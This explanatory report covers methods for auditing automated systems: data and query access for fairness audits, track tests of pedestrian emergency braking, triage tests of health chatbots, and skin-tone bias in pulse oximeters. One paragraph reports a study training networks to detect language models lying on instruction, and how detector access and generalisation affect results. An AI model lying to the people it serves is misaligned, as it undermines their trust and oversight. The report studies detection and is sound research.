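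The bare counts were surprisingly reliable, even with random noise added to protect privacy. Zaccour and colleagues added the noise using differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the published figures. With a sample of 1,000, the auditor was very unlikely to draw the wrong conclusion at moderate levels of privacy protection, and larger samples allowed much stronger protection. A company could therefore publish such counts without exposing its customers. However, an auditor can't tell from the counts why a gap between groups exists, and the company decides which groups to count.

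Individual records allow much more analysis, but they can also mislead in more ways. When Zaccour and colleagues removed 70% of the sample, the share of estimates that fell within the range from the full audit dropped from 100% to 68%. In one case, the model predicted reoffending more often for Black parolees than for white parolees, by 7 percentage points, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people wrongly suggested that white parolees were worse off. So did 25% of samples of 500.

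Missing data had surprisingly large effects. When 1% of the values of the five most important inputs were missing, all from the disadvantaged group, just 72% of estimates stayed within the original range, although the auditor's overall conclusion often stayed the same. Leaving out an important input altogether could hide a large gap. Outside auditors often don't have a full list of the inputs, so they can't know that one is missing.

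The worst results came from synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate the statistics of real ones. Companies like to offer these because they seem to avoid privacy problems. In all the tests, fewer than one estimate in ten fell within the range from the real data, and the synthetic records consistently made gaps look smaller. Data from one of the four generators made the groups look equal regardless of the real gap. Replicas of the model worked about as well as the model's own predictions for a given number of test records, but to build a replica the auditor needed extra records and an accurate description of the original. The study covers two datasets and yes-or-no predictions, so the exact percentages are specific to them, but synthetic data failed so badly and consistently that the problem probably applies more widely.

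If the company provides query access instead, the auditor can choose which questions to ask. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing them. The auditor trains two stand-in models that match all the answers so far, one with the largest gap between groups that those answers allow and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the cases where the two models disagree most, and repeats both steps until the two gaps are close.

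They tried it on a hate speech detector that they had deliberately biased, and on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini, which had to identify people's professions from their biographies. They measured how much groups differed in how reliably the model ranked a positive case above a negative one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares how many queries the method and random sampling balanced across groups took to bring the average error below a given level.

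| Task | Permitted error | Chosen queries | Balanced random sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Professions | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Professions | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The savings are large when the auditor needs precision and modest otherwise. In the last row, a simpler variant needed only 100 queries. But the method saves only queries. Hartmann and colleagues started with about 50,000 texts for each task and assumed that the auditor knew the right answer and the relevant group for every one. Few queries are enough because the stand-in models predict the audited model's answers to the texts that the auditor hasn't queried. For a chatbot priced by the query, this could make frequent audits affordable. For the watch, running another recording through the software costs almost nothing, and the expensive part is the heart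 examination. An auditor who can only query the model must also assume that the company gives auditors and customers the same model.

Goyal and colleagues found that their auditing networks gained more from extra queries than from a view of a classifier's hidden layers. Using a larger network cut the error in the estimated gap in selection rates by 0.02 to 0.10, about as much as extra queries did, and helped most when the network had many queries to learn from. If a company denies an auditor deeper access, the auditor can therefore compensate to some extent with more data and computing power, at least when measuring this kind of gap.

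Goyal and colleagues trained networks to detect when four language models were lying on instruction. With 3,000 transcripts and no view of the hidden layers, the networks scored 0.90 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only 100 transcripts and a view of one hidden layer, they scored 0.92, and seeing more layers added almost nothing. However, networks with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on other kinds, and for some of these, more access made the results worse. The value of access also varied between models. Using only the text of the replies, the networks scored 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for a model from the French company Mistral, so a regulator who tested only Gemma might set an access requirement that is too low for Mistral's model.

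## Controlled tests of emergency braking and health chatbots

Outsiders who cannot see a product's code or its users' records can still test it with cases they build themselves. In a controlled test, the tester fixes the conditions, changes one thing and measures the response. For example, a tester drives a car at a dummy repeatedly, changing only the dummy's jacket, or gives a chatbot the same symptoms twice, changing only the patient's race. Laboratory tests of pulse oximeters work the same way. The tester knows the right answer in advance, having placed the dummy or written the symptoms. However, the results may not hold in the other conditions in which the public will use the product.

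### How a car brakes for a pedestrian

Pedestrian emergency braking relies on one or more forward-facing cameras and, in some cars, radar. Software searches the images for people, draws a box around each one it finds and gives it a confidence score. If the score is high enough and the car is on course to hit the person, the system warns the driver, and it brakes if the driver does nothing. An outside tester sees only whether the car warns the driver and brakes. When a car fails to slow, the tester can't tell whether the software missed the pedestrian or detected them but gave the detection too low a score.

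The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, rates emergency braking systems on a test track. Rating tests vary the car's speed, the light and the size of the dummy, but usually not its clothes. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the adult and child dummies in its standard test both wear a black shirt and blue trousers.

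Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested braking with different pedestrian clothing and road lighting. They drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road from the near or far side. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Strips in this pattern help human drivers recognise a walking person, and road workers wear something similar. The crosswalk had no lighting, 10 lux, or the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends. The table gives the average reduction in speed before the car reached the dummy, with the headlights on low beam. A reduction below 100% means the car hit the dummy.

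| Car | Street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
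| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs and the Mazda in 88% of its 59. The Subaru hit it once in 53 runs. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the strips at any light level. High beams helped when the dummy wore black on an unlit road. With them on, the Honda slowed by 40% and the Mazda by 68%, but they would still have hit a person at 15 mph and 8 mph respectively.

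IIHS had earlier rated the CR-V "advanced" in its night test and the Forester "superior", the top grade. It had not rated the CX-5 at night. A buyer who relied on the ratings would have expected the CR-V to do somewhat worse than the Forester, but would have had no way of knowing that a reflective jacket could stop the CR-V from braking at all.

Nobody outside the companies knows why the strips had this effect. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected separate bright segments instead of a whole human figure. They also suspect that the standard dummies used by testers around the world contributed, because software developed to recognise those dummies may recognise little else. They recommend that testing organisations vary the dummies' clothing.

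Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People* included replies from Mazda and Honda. Mazda said its engineers were already using the results, particularly for night-time pedestrian scenarios. Honda said it would analyse them closely, and called the testing "non-standard". Honda is right about that, but road workers also wear clothing that the standard test doesn't use.

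### What three cars can show

A test of three models cannot show what share of cars on the road have this problem. Kidd and Spivey also ran each combination of car, clothing and light at most six times and did no significance tests, so the Honda's drop from 95% to 62% as the light increased may well be noise. The result for the strips is much firmer, despite the few runs. If a car fails in all of a dozen runs, one can be 95% confident that it fails more than three quarters of the time in those conditions. The Subaru's results also showed that 2023 technology could do the task. However, the strips in the test were on black cloth, while road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow, so the result may not carry over.

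Field data, unlike controlled tests, can show whether cars with these systems hit fewer people. RevZilla's *Reflective gear may confuse emergency-braking driver aids* (2025) summarises a 2022 study in which Jessica Cicchino of IIHS examined about 1,500 police-reported crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020. Cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall. The odds of such a crash were 32% lower in daylight and 33% lower under artificial light, but Cicchino found no difference on unlit roads at night.

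The average benefit of 27% is real and valuable, but it masks how much less the systems do on unlit roads. Nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen in darkness, although some of those are on lit streets, where the field data do show a benefit. There may still be a small benefit on unlit roads, but the finding fits earlier track tests in which, on average, cars on low beam braked later and less at night than by day. The crash records could not have revealed the problem with reflective strips, because police reports rarely describe victims' clothing in that much detail and few victims would have been wearing the strips.

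Kidd told Streetsblog that governments should keep advising pedestrians to wear reflective clothing, because human drivers do see it. This seems right, because emergency braking is a backup for the driver, and helping the system detect pedestrians isn't worth making them less visible to the driver.

Until 2024, IIHS gave separate ratings for day and night. Its ratings now emphasise night-time performance, which it says automakers are working to improve in response. Regulation is moving more slowly. In May 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, adopted a rule that requires emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on all new cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) sets out the rule's terms and what has happened to it since. Cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them automatically at up to 45 mph. NHTSA expected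 the whole rule, which also covers crashes between vehicles, to save at least 360 lives a year.

An amendment in the Federal Register (2024) corrected an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian but left most of the emergency braking rule unchanged. The carmakers' trade association sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court that it was drafting a proposal to give manufacturers two more years. As of late April 2026, the original deadline of September 2029 was still in effect.

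### Which pedestrians the detectors miss

IIHS's dummies vary in size but not in skin tone, so its track tests cannot show whether cars detect people with some skin tones less reliably than others. Researchers have studied this using street photographs in which someone has already marked every pedestrian. They run pedestrian detectors, the part of the system that finds people in an image, on these photographs and count the misses in each group.

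*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) was an early audit of this kind and found that detectors did clearly worse on children, but the detectors it tested are now outdated. In the largest comparison here, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of European and American street scenes. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as male or female and as adult or child. Skin tone labels already existed for the American images, and the European ones contained too few darker-skinned people to compare. The table gives the average miss rates of the eight detectors.

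| Group | All images | Day | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. All eight had a significant gap, and it appeared in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Better detectors still had the gap. Faster RCNN, for example, missed 5.2% of adults but 26.1% of children. Li and colleagues think the likely reason is size, because a child fills fewer pixels in the image. If so, the gap comes from a limitation of the detectors rather than careless training.

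The detectors missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often than darker-skinned people, by an average of 0.44 points, though *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier research that found the opposite. The average combines gaps in both directions. Three general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by 2 to 4 points, while three of the four detectors built specifically for pedestrians missed darker-skinned people more often. The largest gap among those three was 3.4 points, for a detector that missed more than 60% of all pedestrians. With 789 darker-skinned and 2,724 lighter-skinned pedestrians, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in that detector only if the gap were about 5.5 points or larger. The data therefore rule out a skin tone gap on the scale of the one for children, but not a modest one in an individual detector.

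Women and men fared almost equally by day. At night, six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often.

None of these figures is the chance that a car will hit someone, because a car sees a pedestrian in many successive images and can miss a few without harm. The labels covered only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, so real streets include harder cases. The tests also used research models, not the software in production cars or robotaxis, which may combine cameras with other sensors. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* extends the method to another eight detectors and to posture, such as which way pedestrians face and whether something hides their joints. It does not repeat the comparison of children and adults, which most needs repeating, preferably on production cars.

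### Emergencies in a chatbot's inbox

Tests of health chatbots use a vignette in place of the dummy. A vignette is a short written case for which doctors have agreed on the right advice. Most recent tests concern triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. Telling a patient with an emergency to see a doctor in two days is the equivalent of failing to brake.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. Three doctors assigned each case to one of four levels, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department". The team ran each of the 60 cases in 16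 variants, which produced 960 answers. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, whether a friend gave an opinion, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance.

In 33 of 64 answers to emergency cases (52%), ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended medical care to 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home, but sent none of them to the emergency department.

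The headline failure rate of 52% comes from 64 answers about just two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate set of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the product got all 128 answers right. Pooling the two sets gives 33 failures in 192, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the product fails real users, because the test didn't use a sample of their emergencies. It did find a worrying pattern, in which the product recognised well-known emergencies but did worse when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to progress. In one asthma answer, the product noted an early sign of failing breathing and then explained it away.

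The controlled design gave its clearest result on the crisis banner, a message that directs users to a suicide helpline. One case described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 variants that gave symptoms alone and in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger. Only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts triggered the banner. An unreliable banner affects many people, because more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI figures cited by Medical Economics.

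OpenAI's spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of real performance. Researchers could test this claim. The company also says that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment, but this is a weak argument because people will ask about emergencies whatever the terms of use say.

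### A letter or a sentence

Ramaswamy and colleagues had asked for a single letter from A to D, forbidden clarifying questions and told the model to use only the information in the message. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic version of all 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. A doctor checked that the vignettes rewritten in a patient's voice kept the facts and the urgency. The results below are for the same four emergency vignettes that produced the 52%.

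| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-rated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, with the exam-style instructions | Letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original, without those instructions | Prose | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Prose | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | One letter only | 21% |

The models' apparent failure rate tripled when the answer format changed. All the prose answers graded as not urgent enough were only one level too low, and most were not bad advice. A typical answer to the ketoacidosis case told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The four-level scale has no level for conditional advice like this, so the two language models that graded the answers put it under "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 cases, 60% of the prose answers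 made the next step depend on something the patient had yet to check or report.

OpenAI's objection therefore has some force, but not much. Dropping the exam format made the measured results for emergencies worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had argued in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation rescues the models' performance, but they withdrew that as a general claim. The models failed on the asthma case without measurements in every format, though the doctor who reviewed the answers doubted that it was a clear emergency, so part of the dispute is between doctors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' data, ChatGPT Health under-rated one of the four basic vignettes, while 17% of the six models' answers were under-rated, but four answers are too few to tell whether ChatGPT Health performs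 differently from the six models.

In psychiatry, by contrast, chatbots mostly overrate urgency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 112 cases at four levels of urgency. Of the 786 wrong answers, 97% were too urgent. For cases that needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots were right only 20% of the time. They underrated the urgency in 23 of 415 answers about emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). The interval is wide because those answers concern only 28 different emergencies.

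A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies, so the 5.5% means little without the other two figures. The chatbots also gave no warning of their mistakes, since they reported high confidence in all 23 of the missed emergencies. Newer models were not reliably safer. In four comparisons between an older and a newer model of the same family, the share of emergencies caught rose in two, stayed level in one and fell in one. (Two of the researchers work at Microsoft AI, and Microsoft, which has its own health chatbot, paid for the clinicians' ratings. None of the 15 chatbots was Microsoft's.)

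*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a smaller British comparison, reported better results for chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies, while the National Health Service's online symptom checker recommended a phone call from a nurse for one of them, a sudden form of glaucoma. Five cases are too few to settle much, but they do show that the alternative to a chatbot also makes mistakes.

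### The same symptoms in a different patient

Ramaswamy and colleagues changed only the patient's race or sex, as economists once did with applicants in invented job applications, and found no significant effect of either. ChatGPT Health under-rated 17.0% of the clear-cut cases when the patient was Black and 14.3% when the patient was white, but the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them. One ketoacidosis case was under-rated in four of eight answers for Black patients and one of eight for white patients, but chance alone would produce a difference that large more than a quarter of the time.

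*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a much larger experiment that did find differences. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with identical clinical facts and different social labels, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients labeled as high-income.

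These results are compatible. Omar and colleagues had enough answers to detect small differences and asked about more than urgency, but they tested general models rather than ChatGPT Health. OpenAI may have reduced the bias in ChatGPT Health, or the smaller test may have missed it. Omar and colleagues also found that several of the labels led to more care. Unnecessary invasive procedures and psychiatric referrals are harmful too, so an audit that counts only under-rated emergencies is too narrow.

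### Why exam scores don't settle it

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing questions, and companies and journalists often cite these scores as evidence that a chatbot gives sound advice. In an exam question, someone with medical training has already selected and organized the relevant facts. A person at home with a headache has to decide what to mention, understand the reply and act on it.

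In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever that person would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

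When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but in conversation with participants they did so in only 66% to 73%. Fewer than 35% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition, significantly worse than in the control group. Participants with a chatbot correctly identified what to do next less than 45% of the time, no better than those without one.

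Participants left important symptoms out of their first message in 16 of the 30 transcripts that the team read closely. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. In the worst example, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

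Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted this. They picked 236 exam questions on the same conditions, and the models mostly passed. On some topics, a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. Using language models to play the patients did not predict the results much better. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results.

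All three models are old. Newer ones may draw out missing symptoms better, and in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test 37% of prose answers asked the patient a direct question. Only another trial with real users can show whether that is enough. Better advice may not be enough either, because people also have to follow it. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* compared ChatGPT with Ada, a purpose-built symptom checker, in a trial. Participants' accuracy rose from 53% to 65% with Ada and did not change with ChatGPT. Even with Ada, participants who started out wrong and received correct advice switched to the right answer only 37% of the time.

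## Pulse oximeters in the laboratory and in hospital

A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip and displays an estimate of how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Most oximeters convert light measurements into a percentage using a calibration curve that the maker fits to data from volunteers, not machine learning. They are still one of the most useful cases for studying audits, because both the test they have to pass and its failure to protect some patients are well documented.

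### From light to a percentage

Oxygen saturation is the share of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, that is loaded with oxygen. A normal reading is between 95% and 100%. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more red light, and haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more infrared. An oximeter therefore uses two wavelengths, 660 and 940 nanometres, and measures how much of each gets through the finger. The arteries swell with every heartbeat and absorb a little more light, so the device can separate a pulsing signal, which comes from arterial blood, from a steady one, which comes from everything else in the finger. It then calculates a ratio:

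$$R = \frac{\text{pulsing red} / \text{steady red}}{\text{pulsing infrared} / \text{steady infrared}}$$

The calibration curve converts $R$ into a reading. A common textbook approximation is 110 − 25$R$, so a ratio of 0.6 gives 95% and a ratio of 0.8 gives 90%.

For light of a single wavelength, dividing by the steady signal cancels out the effect of skin pigment, because melanin removes the same fraction of the pulsing and the steady light. But the light-emitting diodes (LEDs) in ordinary oximeters each emit a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The red light that gets through dark skin therefore has a slightly longer average wavelength, at which haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less. This shrinks the pulsing red signal, so $R$ falls and the reading rises. The error should grow as oxygen falls, because more of the haemoglobin is then without oxygen.

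Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, blame these mixed wavelengths and propose single-wavelength light sources. A pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, supports them. As oxygen fell, LED oximeters read progressively higher in dark-skinned volunteers than in light-skinned ones, while a laser prototype showed almost no difference. But mixed wavelengths can't be the whole explanation. According to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, Michael Lipnick of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues wrote in the medical journal JAMA that there is no consensus on why pigment seems to affect only some oximeters.

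### The clearance test

Before selling an oximeter for medical use in the US, a manufacturer needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The main evidence of accuracy comes from a laboratory study in which healthy adults breathe gas containing less and less oxygen, as if they were climbing a very high mountain, until their saturation falls to about 70%. Along the way, staff take samples of arterial blood and measure the true saturation. For $n$ pairs of oximeter reading and blood measurement, the test result is the root mean square error:

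$$A_{rms} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{reading}_i - \text{true value}_i)^2}$$

All pairs from all volunteers go into this one number. The FDA's 2013 guidance set a limit of 3 percentage points for most sensors, and the 2017 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set a limit of 4. Both allowed tests with as few as ten volunteers. The FDA recommended that at least two volunteers or 15% of them, whichever was more, have dark skin, while ISO had no requirement about skin tone. Neither set a separate limit for the volunteers with dark skin.

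Suppose a pulse oximeter reads 3 points too high for a quarter of the volunteers and has no bias for the others, and its random error has a standard deviation of 2 points for everyone. Each group's mean squared error is the square of its bias plus the square of that standard deviation.

| | Share of volunteers | Bias | Random error | Root mean square error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affected | 25% | 3 | 2 | √(9 + 4) = 3.6 |
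| Others | 75% | 0 | 2 | √(0 + 4) = 2.0 |
| Pooled | 100% | | | √(0.25 × 13 + 0.75 × 4) = 2.5 |

With two affected volunteers out of ten, the pooled error is 2.4 points, so the device passes the 3-point limit. The bias could reach 5 points before the pooled error hit that limit. The device would fail if the laboratory tested only the affected group.

A 3-point bias matters because doctors act on thresholds. Suppose people whose true saturation is 88% are advised to get help at a reading of 92% or lower. If random errors follow a bell curve, about 2% of readings in the unaffected group will be above 92%, compared with about 31% in the affected group, whose readings average 91%.

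Manufacturers have other ways to get a good result. They can run the study themselves, and many warm the volunteers' hands, which improves blood flow and strengthens the signal. Patients with poor circulation don't have their hands warmed in this way. Lipnick and colleagues cite data suggesting that warming could also mask differences between skin colours.

It is also unclear how many manufacturers followed the FDA's voluntary recommendation about dark-skinned volunteers. Kadija Ferryman of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues searched 767 public clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, as Sleep Review reports. They found at least one term in 4.1% of summaries from before 2013, 13.8% of those from 2013 to 2015, and 25% (67 of 268) of those from 2016 to 2024. A summary can leave out a test that the manufacturer did, so the true share may be higher than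 25%. But many of the summaries that contained a term only called the volunteers "dark" or "light", or gave their ethnicity.

Those labels are unreliable too. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* (2024) compared a common skin colour scale, judged by eye, with instrument measurements. Observers using the scale often classed people as dark-skinned when the measurements did not put them in that category. A manufacturer could therefore have recruited its two "dark-skinned" volunteers in good faith and still have tested nobody with very dark skin.

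### What hospital blood samples showed

Reports of wrong readings in dark-skinned patients go back almost 40 years, but they had little effect on the rules until the covid-19 pandemic. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan used existing hospital records to compare oximeter readings with arterial blood tests, since seriously ill patients often have both. Among patients with oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients, according to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors.

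These percentages are the share of reassuring readings that were badly wrong, not the share of low-oxygen cases that the oximeters missed. That share would be higher for Black patients if low oxygen were more common among them, even if the oximeters worked equally well on everyone. Race is also only a rough guide to skin tone. Still, a threefold difference was large enough to need an explanation, and the pooled error from the laboratory could not explain it.

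Later research linked the errors to treatment. *Race, oxygen exposure, and retinopathy of prematurity* describes a study of adults in hospital with covid-19, which again found hidden low oxygen more often among Black patients. When doctors did recognise that patients qualified for treatment, the recognition came a median of one hour later for Black patients. Undark mentions another study in which Black covid-19 patients were less likely than white ones to be prescribed dexamethasone, a potentially lifesaving drug. Other differences in care could explain part of this.

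In a 2024 review, *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, nine of 18 prospective studies of patients reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. The largest of the nine had 400 participants in Australia and New Zealand, but only one participant had dark skin, so the study could hardly have detected such an inaccuracy.

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of these weaknesses. The team tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given to covid-19 patients to use at home. The participants were 903 adults in 24 intensive care units, where staff were taking arterial blood anyway. The team deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin and measured skin tone with an instrument. They collected 11,018 oximeter readings, each paired with a blood measurement.

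At the same true saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a patient with typical dark skin than for one with typical light skin, depending on the model. Because the health service had told patients at home to seek help at 94% or lower, Martin and colleagues counted how often an oximeter showed more than 94% when the true value was 92% or less. Across the five models, this miss rate ranged from 7.6% to 62.2% for darker skin and from 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin. On every model, it was at least 2.3 times as high for darker skin. False alarms were less common in patients with darker skin.

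The choice of oximeter model mattered as much as skin tone. In dark-skinned patients, the best model missed fewer cases than the worst model did in light-skinned patients. A health service that looked only at the gap between groups could choose a device that is equally bad for everyone.

Estimating error separately by skin tone doesn't help much if the error measure is insensitive to differences between skin tones. Martin and colleagues estimated root mean square error this way and found no consistent pattern. All five models read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones, so an upward shift in dark skin increases the error when oxygen is low but can reduce it when oxygen is normal. Random error is also large enough to mask a shift of about a point.

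These patients were very ill, and poor circulation may have made the bias larger than it would be in people at home. Only 16% of the blood samples had a saturation of 92% or lower, so the miss rates are based on a small part of the data. However, the direction of the bias was the same for all five models.

The errors also affect other tools that use oximeter readings. Sleep clinics count pauses in breathing partly by the drop in oxygen that follows. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that in Black participants, this method detected about 20% fewer of the breathing events visible in airflow recordings than it did in white participants. Machine learning models may also learn the bias. In *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), researchers trained models to predict patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. The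 models scored 0.72 when the oxygen readings came from an oximeter and 0.60 when they came from a line in the artery (random guessing would score 0.5). A hospital model that predicts which patients will deteriorate could therefore treat two equally ill patients differently because of the sensor.

### Thirty-four oximeters, four standards

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) applied the laboratory test to 34 models and judged the results by four standards, two existing and two that regulators were then preparing. Each model's results came from at least 24 healthy volunteers, at least a quarter of them with dark skin. The table gives the results for groups of 24.

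| Standard | What it limits | Models that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO, 2017 | Pooled error, 4 points | 28 of 34 |
| FDA, 2013 | Pooled error, 3 points | 22 of 34 |
| ISO, anticipated | Pooled error and difference in bias by skin tone | 21 of 34 |
| FDA, anticipated | Pooled error and difference in bias by skin tone, with stricter criteria | 1 of 34 |

Only 11 of the 34 models read higher in dark skin than in light skin across the whole range, so it would be wrong to conclude that 33 are biased. The FDA's new criteria require statistical confidence that a device is within the limits, and the agency recommends testing 150 volunteers. With 24 volunteers, a good device can fail for lack of data. More models passed when the groups were larger.

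The bias in the 11 models is avoidable with existing technology, since the other 23 had no detectable bias, although a small bias in some of them could have gone unnoticed. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* also found little bias in a single device. In more than 10,000 data points from nine studies, the only statistically significant difference in bias between dark and light skin was 0.28 points.

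The most worrying result for an auditor came from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew different groups of volunteers from their data and reapplied the criteria. Eighteen of the 34 models could pass or fail depending on which volunteers were in the group. Some people's fingers are harder to read than others', and a few of them in a group of 24 can decide the outcome. A manufacturer can therefore pass by luck, or cheat by testing more people than it needs and reporting the group that gave the best result.

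### The FDA's draft and its critics

In January 2025 the FDA published draft recommendations, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). They raise the number of volunteers from ten to at least 150 and the number of paired measurements to at least 3,000. At least a quarter of the volunteers must fall into each of three skin tone groups on the Monk scale, a chart with ten shades. Half of those in the darkest group must also have very dark skin as measured by an instrument.

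The pooled error must still be below 3 points, but now the upper end of its 95% confidence interval must be too. The draft also limits the difference in bias between skin tones to 3.5 points when true saturation is 85% or lower and 1.5 points when it is higher. The made-up device with a 3-point bias in dark skin would fail the 1.5-point limit, though with enough data it could meet the requirement for pooled error.

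The rules for choosing volunteers may matter as much as the tighter limits, since 18 of 34 models could pass or fail depending on which volunteers were chosen. Manufacturers should take volunteers consecutively from the available pool and analyze the data from everyone enrolled, even if some of the data are missing. Volunteers whose data were used to fit the calibration curve should not take part in the accuracy test. Machine learning developers separate training data from test data for the same reason.

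Critics disagree about whether the draft is too strict or too lenient. Martin and colleagues point out that the 1.5-point limit is at the top of the range they found in the five home models, where it was associated with large differences in missed cases. The consumer group Public Citizen noted that 13 of 33 devices in one set of tests failed even the 2013 accuracy standard. By contrast, RAPS reported that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association asked the FDA to withdraw the draft and adopt ISO's revised text, arguing that many of the draft's recommendations lacked a scientific or statistical rationale. The device maker Medtronic also objected to the draft's departures from ISO.

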